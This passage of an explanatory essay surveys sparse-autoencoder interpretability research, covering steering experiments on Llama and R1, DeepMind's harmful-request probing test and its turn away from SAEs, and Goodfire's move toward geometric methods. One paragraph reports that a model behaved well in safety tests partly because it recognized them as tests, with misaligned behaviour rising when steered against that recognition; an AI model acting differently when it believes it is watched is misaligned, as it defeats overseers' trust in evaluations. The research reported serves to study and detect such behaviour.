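Steering can also lose its effect because it pushes activations outside the range the model normally uses. Bigelow and colleagues' formula implies that more strength always produces more of the target behaviour. In Llama 3.1 8B this held only up to a point, so they restricted their main analysis to the range in which the behaviour changed steadily. *Alleviating Hallucination in Reasoning Tasks with Training-Free Uncertainty-Guided Steering* (2026) reports a similar turning point in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. The model's accuracy on two reasoning tasks improved with moderate steering and began to fall at the highest strength tested. The benefit of steering can therefore shrink at high strength in models other than reasoning models too, although a loss of accuracy differs from a coherent return to the original behaviour.

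That return can't be explained by the activation moving back towards its original value, because adding more of the feature direction moves it steadily further away. Suppose the original activation has length 10 and is at right angles to a feature direction of length 1. The cosine similarity between the steered and original activations is 0.89 at strength 5, 0.71 at strength 10 and 0.32 at strength 30. If R1's original behaviour comes back, the later layers must be producing it from a very different activation.

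They might do so if they respond to the Division direction only at strengths within its normal range. Past that range, R1 could rely on the word "times" in the prompt, whose activations the steering did not change. This conjecture would account for the order of events that Goodfire described without requiring R1 to be aware of any confusion.

Goodfire's later research supports the more general point that a straight line can leave the region a model uses. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". The model's average activations for the seven possible answers lie roughly on a circle. The team moved the activation from one day to another, either in a straight line or along the curve. On the curved path, the most likely answer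 passed through the days in order. The straight path cuts across the middle of the circle, where the answer jumped between days that aren't neighbours. Goodfire's May 2026 summary of the work, *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, reports that some of the predicted words weren't days. Across four such tasks, outputs on straight paths strayed on average 2.8 times as far from the model's normal outputs as those on curved paths.

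Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a related result from a small model that predicts images of a car in a valley. Some straight paths passed through "voids" where the images were garbled, then reached another valid activation, so the car jumped to a new position. So behaviour can become sensible again as steering continues. But the garbled stage came first in this model and last in R1. None of this work involved steering R1 or pushing a model past the intended destination, so it makes a geometric explanation of the R1 result plausible but doesn't test it.

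Massive activations raise a separate doubt about whether a steering effect comes from what a feature's label describes. Delisle and Tan trained top-k SAEs on ten models and found that massive activations can put up to 99.9% of the variation in a model's activations along a single direction. The SAEs rebuilt that direction from dozens of features, whose other components cancelled out. Steering with only one of these features would add its other components without cancelling them, which could disrupt the model for reasons unrelated to the label. Delisle and Tan removed features but did not steer with them. Only about 1% of the active features in each dictionary were of this kind, so the Division and Answer Quickly features probably are not. A laboratory with R1's activations could check by comparing each feature's direction with the dominant one.

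## Google DeepMind's turn away from sparse autoencoders and Goodfire's answer

On 26 March 2025, about three weeks before Goodfire released its SAEs for R1, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving less priority to fundamental research on SAEs. The team had spent much of 2024 on the technique and had published Gemma Scope, a large open set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models. In the announcement, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues pointed out that nobody has a list of the concepts a model uses, so there is nothing to check an SAE's dictionary against. They therefore compared SAEs with a simpler method on a downstream task, one that people can state and score without mentioning interpretability.

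### A test on harmful requests

The task was to detect prompts in which a user wants help with something harmful. Smith and colleagues used activations from layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, a nine-billion-parameter model. The simpler method was a linear probe, a classifier trained on labelled examples. It multiplies each number in the activation x by a learned weight and adds up the results:

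score = w · x + b

An SAE probe does the same with the strengths of k chosen features:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_k f_k + b

A linear probe can use any pattern that separates the training examples, including accidental ones. Smith and colleagues expected a probe limited to a few features to pick out concepts such as danger or violence and ignore accidental patterns. If so, it should do better than the linear probe on an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, where the data differ in kind from the training data.

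They had 4,046 prompts for training, 1,014 for validation and 3,850 for the OOD test. Some harmful prompts were disguised, and some harmless ones contained alarming text but asked only for something innocuous, such as a word count. The OOD prompts came from other collections, with kinds of disguise and innocuous request that were not in the training data.

The measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen harmful prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The linear probe scored 1.0 in training and validation and about 0.999 on the out-of-distribution (OOD) set, where it ranked roughly one pair in a thousand wrongly.

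Single SAE features did much worse and mostly could not separate even the training examples. With about 20 features, an SAE probe fitted the training data and did almost perfectly on new prompts of the same kinds, but its performance dropped noticeably on the OOD set. The team had predicted the opposite.

One possible reason was that the Gemma Scope SAEs had been trained on ordinary text and not on the model's chat replies. Smith and colleagues fine-tuned them on chat data, which closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Training new SAEs on chat data from scratch worked no better.

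In another experiment, the team removed the limit on the number of features by training a linear probe on the SAE's full reconstruction of each activation. This probe scored only 0.002 lower than a probe on the real activations for familiar kinds of prompt, but 0.048 lower on the OOD set. If these are differences in AUROC, as seems likely, the share of wrongly ranked OOD pairs rose from about 1 in 1,000 to about 49 in 1,000. With the fine-tuned SAE, the OOD gap was still 0.039. The SAE was discarding information that the probe needed for unfamiliar prompts.

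The linear probe's near-perfect score also limits the test, because an SAE could at best have tied with it. The experiment could reveal a weakness in SAEs, but it could hardly show an advantage over the probe. Smith and colleagues had said in advance that coming close would count in the SAEs' favour.

SAEs did help in one way, by exposing a flaw in the data. In an early version, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks. The team then noticed that some harmless prompts were questions, while every harmful prompt was an instruction. They removed this and other formatting differences before the final comparison. The cleaning also helped the linear probe, which might otherwise have learned the same accidental cues.

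### What DeepMind decided

The team said it was "deprioritising fundamental SAE research for the moment" but would keep SAEs as a tool. It thought the field had invested too much in them and that they were unlikely to transform interpretability soon. However, it explicitly did not commit to giving them up or say that others should stop working on them, and it said it might return to the research if someone made significant progress on the main defects.

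Smith and colleagues called the probing results disheartening but said those results alone were not enough reason to change course. Other groups had reported poor results for SAEs in steering and in removing dangerous knowledge from models. The broadest evidence on probing came from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), which tested SAE probes on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's team, co-wrote both studies, so the two aren't fully independent.

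For each task, Kantamneni and colleagues picked whichever of five standard methods did best on validation data, then picked again with SAE probes added to the list. With plentiful, balanced data, they picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding a method can make results worse if it sometimes does best on the validation data by luck. SAE probes also did not meaningfully improve results when examples were scarce, when one class was much rarer than the other, or when some labels were wrong. On eight tasks where the test data were of a different kind from the training data, SAE probes often did worse than a linear probe.

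Researchers at Anthropic had found that SAE probes had a slight advantage in detecting biology-related misuse when the probe used each feature's highest strength anywhere in the prompt, but Smith and colleagues found that using the highest strength made little difference to their task. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, simple methods could also match SAEs at finding flaws in datasets, which weakens DeepMind's one positive result.

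Known defects of SAEs also contributed to the decision. One is feature absorption, which Goodfire's Tom McGrath illustrated on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. An SAE might have a feature for words starting with "a". If it also has a feature for "aardvark", the sparsity penalty favours activating only the "aardvark" feature on that word, so the first feature comes to mean "starts with a, except aardvark". Someone who relied on the label "starts with a" would miss the exception. Smith and colleagues also mentioned weak activations that don't seem to mean anything, and features that stay inactive on text that fits their labels.

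The team planned next to compare models before and after training, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret "thinking models", another name for reasoning models. Goodfire was about to release SAEs for a reasoning model, so both groups were interested in these models but disagreed about using SAEs to study them.

### The exchange on X

McGrath, Nanda and Anthropic researcher Sam Marks discussed the decision on X, and Marks copied the exchange under DeepMind's post. McGrath was unsure what "fundamental SAE research" covered. He preferred to talk about interpreter models because Goodfire cared more about the goal than the method. He was excited by unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labelled examples, and called it "the only way to actually learn something new".

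To train a linear probe for harmful intent, a researcher must already have that concept in mind and have examples of it. An SAE can be trained without either, so it might reveal something nobody thought to look for.

Nanda agreed that this use remained promising, but said researchers had originally hoped for more from SAEs. They had also wanted each feature to represent a concept crisply, and the whole dictionary to break down the model's activations completely. Nanda argued that if SAEs had achieved that, they should have done better on the probing task.

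Marks doubted that the task tested either hope. He said that even a perfect SAE, with understandable features and nothing missing, might not give a sparse probe any advantage. He thought the experiment instead tested whether classifiers generalize better when they rely on only a few sensible concepts. Smith and colleagues partly conceded this in their post, saying they had become less sure that even an ideal SAE should perform better. Harmful intent might depend on many concepts, or on the judgement of whoever labelled the examples.

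The objection is strong against the probes with 20 features. It does not explain the loss of 0.048 with the full reconstruction, because an SAE that rebuilt the activations exactly would have lost nothing. That loss is better evidence of a defect in these particular SAEs, though it doesn't show whether the features they found were meaningful.

Marks proposed a fairer test, in which a person decides which features a classifier may use by reading their labels. In earlier work, he and his colleagues had reduced a classifier's reliance on gender by removing features related to it, without needing examples that separated gender from the classifier's real task. He acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text had since turned out to work well too. Kantamneni and colleagues had tried something similar by asking OpenAI's o1 model to rank features by how relevant their labels were. Keeping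 only the most relevant feature raised the OOD score by 0.024 and 0.052 on two of the three tasks they tried. These modest gains suggest that the labels carried some useful information.

Nanda replied that probing was only one of his reasons. He wrote that if SAEs were a major advance, good uses for them should not be so hard to find. He would have accepted SAEs doing slightly worse than the linear probe, but he thought the gap was large enough to show that they had failed to find the right concepts. Marks argued more broadly that when a simple classifier beats an SAE, the task needed less interpretability than researchers had thought, whichever tool they used.

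### The R1 release beside DeepMind's test

Goodfire's R1 post appeared after this exchange and does not mention DeepMind. In it, Goodfire acknowledged that SAEs have "a number of known limitations" and don't solve interpretability as a whole, but called them a central part of the current toolbox. DeepMind was also keeping SAEs in its toolkit, and the two companies disagreed mainly about how much further research SAEs deserved.

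The two groups also offered different kinds of evidence. DeepMind chose a concept in advance and measured how well SAEs detected it. Goodfire showed features it had found in R1 and examples of steering with them, but compared neither with a simpler method. For the "Answer Quickly" feature, an obvious comparison would be a prompt asking R1 to think briefly. For "Division", it would be steering with the average difference between R1's activations on division and multiplication problems. Without such comparisons, the examples show that SAE features can change R1's behaviour, but not that an SAE is necessary to do so.

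DeepMind's result doesn't settle whether Goodfire's SAEs are useful either. Gemma 2 9B is much smaller than R1 and wasn't trained for long reasoning, and the test involved a concept that researchers could already define and label. An SAE for R1 could do poorly on such a test and still lead someone to an unexpected feature. To show that it had, Goodfire would need a discovery that others could check, ideally one that someone reading R1's chain of thought would have missed.

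### DeepMind after the decision

DeepMind's team gave a fuller account in December 2025, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team said it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems where it could measure progress on concrete tasks. It thought it had made significant tactical errors in its SAE research by concentrating on reconstruction and sparsity. Lower reconstruction error was clearly an improvement, but nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful for a given purpose.

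The team still considered SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery. SAEs had helped researchers find, for instance, that models internally represent whether they can recall facts about a person or thing. But the team argued that once researchers know what they want to study, they do better to build a dataset for it. It cited Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour, partly because the model recognized that they were tests. When Anthropic steered the model against this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best steering direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better.

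In a footnote, Google DeepMind mentioned a counterexample in which SAEs seemed better for detecting personal information but did worse on English-only data. This appears to be Goodfire's work with the Japanese company Rakuten, published in October 2025. If so, Goodfire had by then made the kind of comparison that its R1 post lacked, though on a different model, and the result partly favoured SAEs.

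Later in December, DeepMind released *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), a far larger set of SAEs than it had released before. It covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, and includes transcoders, related networks that imitate what part of a model computes. The SAEs and transcoders have over a trillion parameters in total, while Goodfire's SAE for R1's mathematics has about 0.4 billion. DeepMind therefore trained roughly 2,400 times as many parameters after deprioritizing the research.

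The release of Gemma Scope 2 is consistent with DeepMind's decision, which concerned research on improving SAEs, not their use. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeats that fundamental research remained a lower priority and expresses hope that others will find the tools useful. In the technical paper, *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) say they made the tools because of a surge of work using SAEs to study models. DeepMind also adopted Matryoshka training, an improvement from the intervening research. It requires a small first group of features to rebuild the activation by itself before larger groups add detail, which discourages absorption.

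### Goodfire's change of emphasis

Goodfire's leaders were cautious about SAEs too. On the Cognitive Revolution podcast, recorded after the R1 release, McGrath said, "We couldn't productively do a single million-dollar training run." Goodfire could afford the computing power, but he didn't think current methods would return a million dollars' worth of information. He also discussed work suggesting that SAEs of any size will leave part of a model's activations unexplained, and he suspected the same would be true of newer types.

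His colleague Dan Balsam saw reason to continue despite poor results in comparisons, because unsupervised learning, he said, often looks worse until it suddenly looks better. Language models trained on huge amounts of general text, for example, once lost to systems built for one task. That precedent can't show in advance which losing methods will improve. Balsam didn't argue that SAEs would, since he thought a full account of a model would need new techniques. In Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* (2025), chief executive Eric Ho likewise listed SAEs beside parameter decomposition, which breaks down a model's weights instead of its activations.

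Goodfire later trained an SAE for the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking on activations from 3 billion tokens. At the speed Goodfire reported, collecting those activations takes 480 processor-hours, or about $1,400 at an assumed $3 an hour. This estimate excludes the cost of engineers and of training the SAE. Goodfire could therefore work at this scale without the million-dollar run that McGrath thought unproductive.

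With the new SAE, Goodfire could turn features up or down while Kimi was writing its chain of thought. Goodfire presented this as an advantage over prompting, which it said generally changes a model's output but not its reasoning. It reported no comparison to support that claim and did not say whether the two surprises from steering R1 also occurred with Kimi.

In February 2026, Goodfire announced that it had deprecated its SAE demonstration interface and API, which let customers steer Llama models with SAE features. Goodfire gave no reason in the notice. The downloadable R1 SAEs don't depend on either.

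Around the same time, McGrath and Balsam described a change of direction in The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* (2026). Goodfire was now looking for geometric structure in activations, and wanted to use interpretability to shape what models learn in training. Its first demonstration of shaping training reduced hallucinations, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. Goodfire could define this problem in advance, and it too chose a probe. The probe was trained to detect hallucinations, and Goodfire used it both to steer the model and to provide a reward in further training.

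McGrath used numbers to explain the interest in geometry. A model may represent them along a helix, and an SAE feature points at one part of that helix. The feature might be strongest for five, weaker for four and six, and weaker still for three. A set of these features can cover the helix, but reading their labels one by one doesn't reveal its shape.

Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* (May 2026) describes three ways an SAE can represent a curved structure. The SAE can give each point its own feature ("shattering"), describe every point with the same few features ("compact capture"), or use features that each cover a region and partly overlap ("dilution"). Goodfire found dilution in real language models. Along a curve representing temperature, for instance, a feature labelled "Cold weather and its effects" is active at one end and a feature for extreme heat at the other.

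Dilution might help explain DeepMind's result, although nobody has tested this. Suppose a researcher wants to detect any mention of temperature but has training examples only about cold weather. A probe limited to a few SAE features would probably rely on the cold-weather one and miss mentions of a heatwave. A linear probe can use directions that aren't in the SAE's dictionary, so it might find one that cold and heat share. If harmful requests vary similarly, an SAE probe could do well on familiar kinds and miss new ones.

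Goodfire's remedy was to group features that tend to activate in related patterns and study the space each group spans. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) presents the research behind the post. Goodfire applied the method to Llama 3.1 8B and recovered several curved structures. Its 2025 post had presented each of the five R1 features on its own. If R1 represents something like confidence in its current approach as a curve, "backtracking" could describe one end of it.

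Goodfire still considered SAEs useful as long as researchers kept their limits in mind, but it did not think grouping SAE features afterwards was the most efficient approach. It was already developing methods to find curved structures directly. In July 2026 it published one for vision models, the block-sparse featurizer, which uses small groups of directions instead of single ones.
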